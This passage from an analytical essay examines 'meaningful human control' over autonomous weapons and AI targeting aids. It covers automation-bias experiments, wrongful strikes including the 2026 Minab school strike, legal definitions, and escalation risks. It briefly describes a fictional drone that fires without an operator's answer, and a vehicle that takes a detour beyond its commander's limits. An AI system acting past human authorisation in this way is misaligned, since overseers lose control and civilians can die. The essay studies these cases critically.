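This is good evidence that soldiers don't trust machines blindly, but weaker evidence that they catch errors, because it compares trust in a machine with trust in a colleague. Someone who approves almost everything from a human officer, and slightly less from a machine, would show aversion to the machine in this experiment and still be a poor reviewer. One reader of Schneier on Security also wondered whether the participants took more care because they knew they were in a study.

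In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched 12 short clips in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and was allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera had a large effect on how often participants chose correctly, but the labels, whether right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect. With 81 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect from the labels.

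The researchers had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and the trainees could see the stranger for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see. An officer who reviews a set of coordinates, or a judgement drawn from thousands of intercepted messages, does not see the target directly.

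None of these experiments lasted long enough for anyone to get bored or come to depend on the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who sees that a third of the example munition's matches are wrong has good reason to stay alert. With only 50 civilian vehicles in the area, one match in twenty would be wrong, and an operator who had just approved 19 correct matches might not check the next one carefully.

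### Wrongful strikes under human control

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran alleged that the attack was deliberate, but the United States denied this and said the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own judgement. The navy's inquiry is less clear-cut. It found that the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In both Kahn and colleagues' account and the navy's, the people in control made the fatal mistake even though the ship's system had more accurate information.

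Six years later, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes how it happened. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. Someone aboard an airborne control aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the no-fly zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths. The case shows that several people can each have some control over an attack without any of them having the necessary facts. It is not evidence of automation bias, because no software chose the target.

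The article concludes that armies should have to prove that a weapon identifies targets better than people do, instead of relying on a person in each attack. It judges the machine vision of 2019 far too unreliable to pass this test against moving targets, so at the time its conclusion still left people in charge of most strikes.

Two accidents with the American Patriot missile system fit the usual fear about automation more closely. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen from their own side. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification equipment, and partly to the units' established practice, which favoured the automated settings. The deaths and the technical failures are well established, but it is harder to divide the blame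 between the machine that misclassified the aircraft and the people used to trusting it.

Much less is certain about Gaza. Kahn and colleagues report that the Israeli military used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. According to a passage from the Israeli study that a reader posted at Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets early in the war, and reports suggested that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. One person working at that speed could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, whereas spending an hour on each name would take 18 people a year of work.

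Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of approval in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Israeli doctrine leaves the decision to use force to a commander, and Tal Mimran, an Israeli international lawyer quoted by AFCEA, describes Gospel as a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. That doesn't show how often they did so, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the military's own records. But if commanders knowingly accepted a high rate of error, longer reviews by junior officers would not have removed the cause, because the people in control would have chosen the risk.

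### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that planners had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

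President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That month the UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. Washington did not reply to the investigators' three letters.

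The role of AI is more disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets in the campaign. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Officials involved in an unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to the summary of Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources instead blamed people.

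Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in this case too, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus was giving his opinion, not reporting the result of an inquiry. Lawmakers say an outside general submitted a first version of the Pentagon's investigation in April, but Central Command kept it, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

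These accounts could all be true. The software may have recommended the site, and a person may have approved it, based on the same outdated record. Semafor notes that public information showed a school there, and that satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who had only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. In the formula, *f* and *t* would then be nearly equal, because the reviewer would have no evidence that the software lacked. Better image recognition might not have helped either, since the missile apparently hit the place that planners had selected.

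Old data can mislead people even when no AI is involved. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, after the CIA supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. *Technology and Society* attributes that mistake partly to faulty maps and to a review process that failed to catch it. Maven increases the number of targets that pass through such a process. If the share of bad records stays the same, an army that strikes ten times as many targets will make about ten times as many of these mistakes.

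### Would better control help?

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, because AI leaves less time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Supporters of meaningful human control mostly agree. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* argues that the word "meaningful" already implies that just approving an AI's suggestions is not enough. On this view, the Minab strike is a reason for more control, because whoever approved it lacked accurate information, one of the elements on Roff and Moyes's list.

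That reply is fair, but it can become impossible to refute. If people treat every wrongful strike as proof that the control was not meaningful, no strike can count against the requirement, and armies learn little from it. Armies would have to specify beforehand what a reviewer needs and then measure whether it works. An army could slip known false nominations into an exercise and count how many its reviewers reject. Measured rates would then replace the table's assumed ones, and a commander would know whether approval was reducing the risk to 10% or to 30%.

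There is some evidence that training helps. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and West Point teaches all its students to work with AI. But nobody assigned the training at random, and the academy may simply admit more careful people. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. In their statistical model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they accounted for which group a person belonged to, which weakens the simplest explanation, that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and they may behave differently as officers when short of sleep.

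Training also cannot show reviewers what the system has left out, as at Minab, where the missing fact was that the building was a school. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) blames institutions more than individual psychology. A commander cannot weigh options that software has already removed, and an army that rewards speed will teach its officers to treat judgement as a delay.

The evidence on interface design is mixed. In the Israeli study, explanations closed the gap between trust in the machine and trust in human officers, and the team reports that they encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation can also make people more willing to approve a bad recommendation, so trust alone is the wrong measure of success. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations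 that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Warnings can have a drawback too, since the Australian trainees, whom the researchers had warned about errors, seem to have ignored the correct labels along with the wrong ones.

One easy change would be to have operators classify a vehicle before they see the software's answer, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would make the operators' judgement more independent, but neither experiment compared this order with the usual one, so the experiments don't show how many errors it would prevent.

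Forced cross-checks address the Minab error more directly. According to The Decoder, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, the military missed a note saying that the site was a school. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. There are no published results yet, but such a check would plausibly have flagged the school because it adds a second source of information, which a second officer with the same file would not. These checks work best for fixed sites that appear on maps, and would do little to stop the example munition from mistaking a lorry for an armoured vehicle.

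More time might help too, although the experiments hardly test this. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter deadlines and aircraft that were harder to see. Armies may also be reluctant to take more time, since they buy these systems for speed. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note that an American corps used Maven to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

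Careful review of planned strikes would require far fewer than 2,000 people. Shereshevsky gives the example of a system that generates 50 targets a day. If each target needs two hours of checking, 13 people working eight-hour days could check them all, and for fixed buildings they could do much of the work before a war starts. Moving vehicles allow less preparation. The example munition finds a match about every eight minutes on average during its two-hour search. An operator with one munition could study each picture with some care if the vehicle stayed in view. With ten munitions searching similar areas, the operator would have to judge a new match about every 50 seconds.

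## Is human control too vague, or fixed on the wrong moment?

The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify who must have control, when, or over what, though many people who hear it picture an operator approving strikes on a screen. Some critics conclude that it is too vague to serve as law. Others accept the aim but think the debate focuses on the moment of attack, by which point other people have already made the most important decisions.

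### Vagueness

The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three governments that all endorse the phrase. State X takes it to require a human in the loop, State Y a human on the loop, and State Z considers the original programming sufficient. The wording does not determine which of them is right. The phrase was still in use ten years later, appearing in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November urging states to act.

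Longer definitions tend to shift the vagueness to other terms. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that operators should make informed decisions, with sufficient information and proper training. Crootof points out that states would argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper". The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report listed elements of control that states had suggested, including human judgement to the extent that IHL requires it. Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), asks whether this means only existing rules or new ones as well. If it means only existing rules, that element adds nothing to them.

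Defenders usually reply that law is full of vague terms. Drivers must take "reasonable" care, and courts have worked out what that involves case by case. UNIDIR compared the phrase with "unnecessary suffering", and Crootof adds the rule against weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". That rule clearly excludes some weapons and permits others, and people can honestly disagree about the rest. States often find it easier to agree on a vague principle and settle its content later. Crootof suggests that states apply the principle of meaningful human control in their legal reviews of new weapons, so that practice gradually gives it meaning. In September 2026, one delegation told the Geneva group that human control was "not new or vague" after more than ten years of discussion, according to a United Nations transcript.

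Crootof's example shows the limits of this reply. Campaigners argued that the rule against indiscriminate weapons already outlawed anti-personnel landmines. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. The general rule did not settle the argument, and more than 100 governments eventually signed a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines by name. "Reasonable care" gained its content because courts decided many disputes and published their reasons. Courts seldom rule on targeting decisions, and armies publish few of their weapon reviews and strike investigations. Ten years of talks in Geneva are a poor substitute for decided cases, so "meaningful" will gain content this way only if governments publish how they apply it.

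A definition can also be too strict. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Crootof cites a think tank's reply that attackers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that a rock cannot be called back once it is thrown. If the definition applied to every attack, it would outlaw many ordinary weapons, as well as ship defences that have to fire before a sailor has time to deliberate. It might also lead a commander to send a piloted bomber when a precision-guided munition would endanger fewer people.

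Crootof therefore treats distinction, proportionality and precautions as minimum requirements, and would reject any interpretation of control that increases the danger to soldiers and civilians. This is sensible, but less helpful when more control would protect civilians and endanger soldiers, for instance by keeping a munition's crew within radio range of the enemy.

### Judgement or mindfulness instead of control

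American officials object to the word "control" more than to "meaningful". In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States said that focusing on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. It distinguishes control over a weapon from judgement over the use of force. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, approving its recommendations by reflex. Automation can also serve people's intentions better by taking control away from them. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed.

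The distinction is sound, but it isn't much of an objection to *meaningful* control. Roff and Moyes used the same example of the button-pusher and said that such a person had no substantive control. Roff has since written, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, that meaningful human control and the Pentagon's "appropriate" human judgement are essentially the same. "Appropriate" is no more precise, and the imprecision is deliberate. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the Pentagon's requirement as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting.

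The United States also argues that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. That counts against a uniform rule, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* also rejects uniform rules and proposes graduated levels of control instead. A better American argument is that states read the control terms differently, and that treating judgement and control as a single standard leaves more room for different readings. The US delegation made this argument during the 2025 negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, and wanted the group to spell out what IHL requires and which measures would help.

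The wording the United States proposed in March 2026 does not meet this demand for precision. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the phrase was "good faith human judgement and care", while more than 70 states supported a binding standard of control. Many delegations considered the US phrase too weak to protect civilians, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. "Good faith" makes honesty a large part of the test, so an officer who sincerely believed that a 1% error rate made the example munition safe might pass it, despite the one in three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. American military lawyers are not unanimous either. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli argues for meaningful human control at the Pentagon.

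Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, would replace "meaningful" control with "mindful" control. He finds "meaningful" passive as well as vague, because an army can have a chain of command and a kill switch that nobody ever touches. A mindful user is attentive, thinks about the wider situation, and notices when tiredness, bias or missing information makes a good decision unlikely. The weapon's interface could help by blocking approval until the user has checked other sources for civilians nearby. After a wrongful strike, investigators could ask whether the user paid attention, trusted the software uncritically or dismissed it blindly.

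The most promising part of this proposal is using mindfulness as a standard for investigations, because published findings would supply the decided cases that the law lacks. As a rule for operators, mindfulness is less precise than Holland Michel suggests. He calls it measurable but doesn't say how to measure it, and attention is hard to reconstruct months later. An attentive officer who had only the outdated file on the Minab school could still have approved the strike. The proposal also concentrates on the user at the screen, and another group of critics thinks the debate went wrong by focusing there.

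### Decisions made before the attack

Merel Ekelhof drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners to study how armed forces choose targets. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, describes a routine case in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound at night through cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander approve the target before take-off. The pilot receives its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon.

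The pilot then flies within range of the compound. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the target, gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law. This looks uncomfortably like pressing a button in response to a computer prompt, although the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it.

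Ekelhof thinks we should ask whether the military organisation has meaningful control over its critical targeting decisions, not whether the pilot does. Many people make these decisions at different times, sometimes before anyone has chosen a weapon. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is "not the only, or best, approach", but that it could still mark the limit of acceptable conduct if people understood control as distributed across the organisation.

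This describes a planned strike on a building convincingly. It fits the example munition less well, because planners cannot approve a particular vehicle that nobody has found yet. Armies do distribute control, but they may not do it well. At Minab the error apparently entered during planning, which supports Ekelhof's view that planning is the place to look for human control, but also suggests that control can fail there.

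Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, makes a related argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In her fictional scenario, a Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The crucial choice was arguably to let the drone fire without an answer. Examining only the operator's role would miss the planner who had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and the engineers who designed it.

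Trabucco looks for control in the design, operational planning and engagement stages. Engineers set the boundaries of the system's behaviour. Planners decide whether to use it at all, and a desert or the open sea poses fewer risks than a city. During the engagement, even the display matters, because "95% likely to be an enemy" may produce a different decision from "a one in twenty chance of killing civilians". Trabucco does not claim that the three stages together provide meaningful control, and they may not. For the example munition, testers know the error rate and intelligence staff know how heavy the traffic is. Both could do their work properly and the officer who launches the munition might still never learn the risk.

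Roff replies that such critics have misunderstood meaningful human control, which she writes always meant "a set of processes and rules" and never physical control of the weapon. That is true of the paper she wrote with Moyes in 2016. But Article 36's original proposal, as Trabucco quotes it, required "a positive action by a human operator" to initiate each attack, and Human Rights Watch insisted in 2016 on control over individual attacks and not just overall operations. The critics are therefore objecting to a position that some advocates did hold. Whether a human initiates the example munition's attack depends on when the attack begins. A human initiates it if it begins when the crew launches the munition, but not if it begins when the munition dives at a vehicle.

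Distributing control also makes it harder to hold individuals responsible. Crootof doubts that even good control would close the responsibility gap, because a well-informed commander has not acted wilfully when a well-tested weapon does something nobody expected. Crootof instead proposes an international system of "war torts", under which states would compensate victims.

### From control to command

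*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command, a doctrine with roots in the Prussian army, to machines. Under this doctrine, the commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues argue that human control, as usually understood, depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt and gives up the speed for which armies buy autonomous systems.

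They illustrate the idea with an unmanned ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. Its commander tells it to stay hidden and report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, and it takes the detour because the overall aim is to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

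The researchers present this as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. For a weapon the same behaviour would be alarming. If a munition ran out of permitted search area, lost its radio link and carried on because its commander wanted the vehicles destroyed, it would be doing what the UN drafters tried to prevent with their measure on mission parameters. An army can court-martial an officer who exceeds orders, but it cannot do that to a munition. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines in the same way, and that armies still need ways to verify that a machine will respect a commander's intent.

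The contrast with control is also smaller than it first appears. The researchers define control narrowly, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. On the broad reading, a commander who sets the purpose and limits of a mission is already exercising control. Their proposal adds the machine's discretion to interpret those limits, which is the part least suited to weapons.

### Can a weapon be under control if nobody is watching it?

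The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that it can. Wood calls the narrow reading a "ban in disguise", because requiring direct control of each attack rules out weapons that work without supervision before anyone asks whether they are safe. It would also rule out many missile defences. The Aegis system can engage more than 100 targets at once, as War on the Rocks notes, and no crew could consider each one separately.

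On Wood's account, people control an unsupervised weapon by choosing beforehand its warhead, range and sensors, where and when it flies, and how closely an object has to match the target profile. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when tractors are unlikely to be out. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people write them, and argues that humans need to be in the policy loop. In theory, restricting the example munition to night-time use works, because its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle falls to 5% if traffic is a tenth as heavy as during the day.

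Wood goes further and suggests that a person who approves every strike can have less control than one who launches a weapon and leaves it. Wood argues that the person who launches it has to think through the targets, bystanders and limits in advance, so the weapon extends that person's will. The user of a decision-support system receives the machine's conclusion first and may defer to it, which Wood calls offloading one's will. The experiments with soldiers suggest that people defer less readily than this implies. Wood still has a fair point that the user sees the machine's conclusion first, but nothing guarantees that a person planning a launch will think carefully.

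The argument has two more serious weaknesses. Wood assumes that states act in good faith, reasoning that no rule would matter to states that don't. Human Rights Watch (2025) gives reason to doubt this assumption. Supporters of cluster munitions often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. Rules differ in how much good faith they need. A limit on where a weapon may be used needs more than a rule that keeps armies from having it, because every commander in every later war must obey the limit.

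The other weakness is that Wood sometimes requires very little for meaningful control. Wood writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is using it with gross negligence. Elsewhere Wood requires users to be competent, meaning they know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to limit it accordingly. Only this second version could serve as a standard, because if blind firing counts as meaningful control, hardly any use of a weapon would fail.

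Yuval Shany, in *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2024), doubts that autonomous weapons deserve so much separate attention. A former Israeli chief of staff said that the Gospel system produced about 100 targets a day in May 2021, whereas human analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. Officers still decide whether to strike, so Gospel is not an autonomous weapon, but at that speed their oversight may be a formality. Shany wants regulators to examine how people and machines work together in practice, whatever the degree of autonomy.

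The "red herring" in the title of Shany's article is the special category of autonomous weapons, not human control. He thinks this category hides problems elsewhere, including problems of control. His argument counts against the characterisation adopted in Geneva, which leaves out systems whose users determine the specific target, but strengthens the case for control as a frame, since the question of human control applies to both Gospel and the example munition.

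### The dilemma

Together, these objections create a dilemma. If control means that someone approves or supervises each attack, a rule requiring it doesn't cover the people who designed the weapon, compiled the target list and decided where to fight. Control could be defined to include everything those people do, but it would then cover testing, legal review and limits on use, and would no longer be an alternative to the frames built around those measures. Zamani's version has this second problem, because he thinks control works better as a structural framework than as a standard for the battlefield, and counts legal reviews as an integral part of it.

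The objection to the narrow reading largely succeeds. Elke Schwarz, in a post for the ICRC (2018), adds that people may be unable to provide such control, given the limits of human attention, how algorithms reach their results and how fast they act. Still, a last look at the target has some value. In the earlier illustration, a vigilant operator cut the example munition's risk from 34% to 10% without knowing how many civilian vehicles were in the area. Planners would need that number to achieve the same reduction by setting limits.

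The objection to the broad reading is only partly right. Broad control includes legal review and much of what rules graded by risk would require. It doesn't include limits on who may buy a weapon, measures against accidental war, or a ban on targeting people, because an army could have excellent control over its munitions and still sell them, start a war with them or aim them at infantry. Even where broad control overlaps with another frame, it can add a demand. A legal review may find that the example munition has lawful uses, but a control requirement would also require the army to give the officer who launches it the error rate and the traffic estimate.

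A harder test for a broad standard is whether it excludes any weapon that a state would want to field. The draft articles that the United States and six allies submitted in Geneva would prohibit weapons designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which no commander would be responsible. Few governments would openly seek any of these. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would prohibit states from making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. Both drafts would allow the example munition, because an army can use it lawfully on a road with no civilian traffic. For most weapons, then, a broad standard restricts particular uses but does not ban the weapon itself.

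One exception is mines that stay armed for years, which armies have often wanted and which would fail a firm requirement that weapons can be switched off or will neutralise themselves. A more modern exception is a weapon that learns during its mission, which even Wood's permissive account excludes. Suppose the enemy camouflages its armoured vehicles and the example munition now recognises only 60% of them. It will make six correct matches and five false ones, so 45% of its matches will be civilian. An army would have good reason to want a version that adapts to the camouflage in flight and recognises 95% of the vehicles again.

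If the adapted software still mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets, the civilian share returns to 34%, and learning has made the munition both safer and more effective. If the error rate rises to 5%, the munition makes 25 false matches and 9.5 correct ones, so 72% of the vehicles it matches are civilian. The officer cannot know at launch which error rate the munition will have. A broad standard that people took seriously would keep this munition out of use until testers could show how much its error rate might change. Under the text adopted in September, a government could reply that the munition is still searching for the same type of vehicle, so its mission parameters have not changed. The stronger obstacle would then be the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

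## Which dangers would remain if every weapon were under human control?

If every army complied perfectly with a rule on human control, officers would know their weapons' error rates, find out who was in the search area and set limits to match. Far fewer civilians would die by mistake. But the rule would govern only how each army uses its own autonomous weapons, and three dangers would remain. Two armies' weapons could set each other off, or tempt one side to strike first. Governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers were at risk. And software could steer decisions to attack without counting as an autonomous weapon.

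### When two controlled forces meet

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a severe crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of self-coordinating drones close to each other. A side that waits to be sure of an attack may lose its drones, so both sides program theirs to react within a split second. One swarm mistakes the glint of the sun for a rocket's flame and fires. The other detects a real attack and fires back, and the two sides are fighting before any officer has worked out what happened.

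This could happen even if both commanders had prepared carefully. Suppose each side has 20 armed drones on patrol, and each drone has a 0.1% chance per hour of mistaking something harmless for an attack. Together the 40 drones fly 960 hours a day, so if their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.999^960, or about 62%. If the drones were ten times as reliable, the chance would be 9% in a day but 94% over a month-long standoff. Each commander can test and limit only their own 20 drones. The drones that return fire make no error, and since every target is a military drone, IHL places few limits on the exchange.

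Rival militaries can't test how their autonomous weapons would interact, because they don't train together or show each other their software. Altmann and Sauer point out that programs already interact badly in markets. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading contributed to a collapse in American share prices before automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that strategists call the military equivalent a "flash war". The comparison is imperfect, since a drone has to fly to its target and eventually runs out of ammunition. But no authority can stop two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

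*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which players managed a conventional conflict and chose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of those systems led to this kind of unintended escalation. Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as governments put forces on alert. This is risky because an opponent cannot see the setting and may learn of it only when the weapon fires. RAND calls the study exploratory, and one game can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen.

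A more recent game at Stanford's Hoover Institution is weaker evidence. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article by one of the players, describes how political staffers and China specialists met in Washington in autumn 2025 to play out a crisis over Taiwan. The game illustrated how an AI-enabled defensive system could make such a crisis escalate out of control. The organisers scripted the crisis, so officials can learn from the game how they might respond to one, but little about how likely one is.

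### Pressure to strike first

Michael Horowitz co-wrote the aircraft-identification study and worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He calls a situation strategically stable if neither side feels pressure to start or escalate a war it does not want. Between nuclear powers, this stability depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, called second-strike capability.

Autonomous weapons could threaten that ability without carrying nuclear warheads. Drones, and software that combines data from many sensors, might track mobile launchers for nuclear missiles or detect submarines in narrow waters. A swarm could then attack the launchers or the antennas that carry leaders' orders. Altmann and Sauer think the possibility of such a strike would make the other side more nervous, even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work.

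Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that leaders may fear losing a fast conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, or authorise local commanders to launch on their own. Both policies leave less time to discover a false alarm. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that military AI can shorten the time for decisions even if it isn't connected to a nuclear weapon.

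A rule on human control meant to uphold IHL would permit all of this, because a missile launcher is a military objective and a strike on one in a remote forest might harm no civilians. The example munition would need only a different target profile to carry out such a strike.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a strike would work. Horowitz notes that a mobile launcher may have moved by the time a weapon reaches it, and that monitoring submarines would take a huge number of sensors and better batteries. Faster software could also give leaders more time to decide how to respond. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, and software confirms the launch in two minutes rather than the six that analysts need, a leader has at most eight minutes to decide instead of four.

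Those extra minutes help only if someone uses them to question the software. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. A future officer who trusted the warning more, or a system with no officer, might not provide that check.

Horowitz expects states that are confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, while more vulnerable ones, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. He acknowledges that this is still mostly theory, because armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. RAND research for the US Air Force found that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail and that the risk is greatest when several act together, so autonomous weapons are more likely to worsen a crisis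 than to create one.

### A lower price for war

Altmann and Sauer also worry about wars that governments start on purpose. A government that sends drones instead of pilots risks fewer deaths among its own forces, so it is likely to face less opposition at home, especially in a democracy. They quote Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, who warned that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory. Autonomous weapons may also be cheap, and swarms are hard to defend against. Altmann and Sauer think these features together create a strong incentive to attack first, though none of them is new.

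Human control does almost nothing to remove this incentive. A person chooses every target for a remotely piloted drone but may be thousands of kilometres from danger. An army could therefore comply with the strictest control rule and still fight without putting its pilots at risk. The rule might increase the risk a little if it forced a munition's crew to stay within radio range of the enemy.

Whether sparing soldiers makes war more likely is disputed. The Forge, an Australian defence website, reports that supporters of these weapons consider them non-escalatory because they reduce the risks to personnel. A government that has lost only a machine has no deaths to avenge, so it can more easily choose not to retaliate. However, the RAND wargame suggests that uncrewed systems may deter an opponent less than crewed ones. Replacing crews with machines might therefore lead to more attacks but less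 retaliation. The net effect is uncertain and probably depends on what the machines are guarding.

The effect on a government's willingness to attack is likely to be greatest in unequal wars, because a government risks least by attacking when the other country cannot reach its soldiers at all. Altmann and Sauer, by contrast, expect runaway exchanges only between opponents that both have autonomous weapons. Saving soldiers' lives is also a benefit, and a country resisting an invasion needs it at least as much as the invader does. A rule about weapons cannot easily deny that benefit to the invader and leave it to the defender. Distinguishing between them is a task for the law on when states may use force, and for the parliaments that can refuse to authorise it.

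### Software that only gives advice

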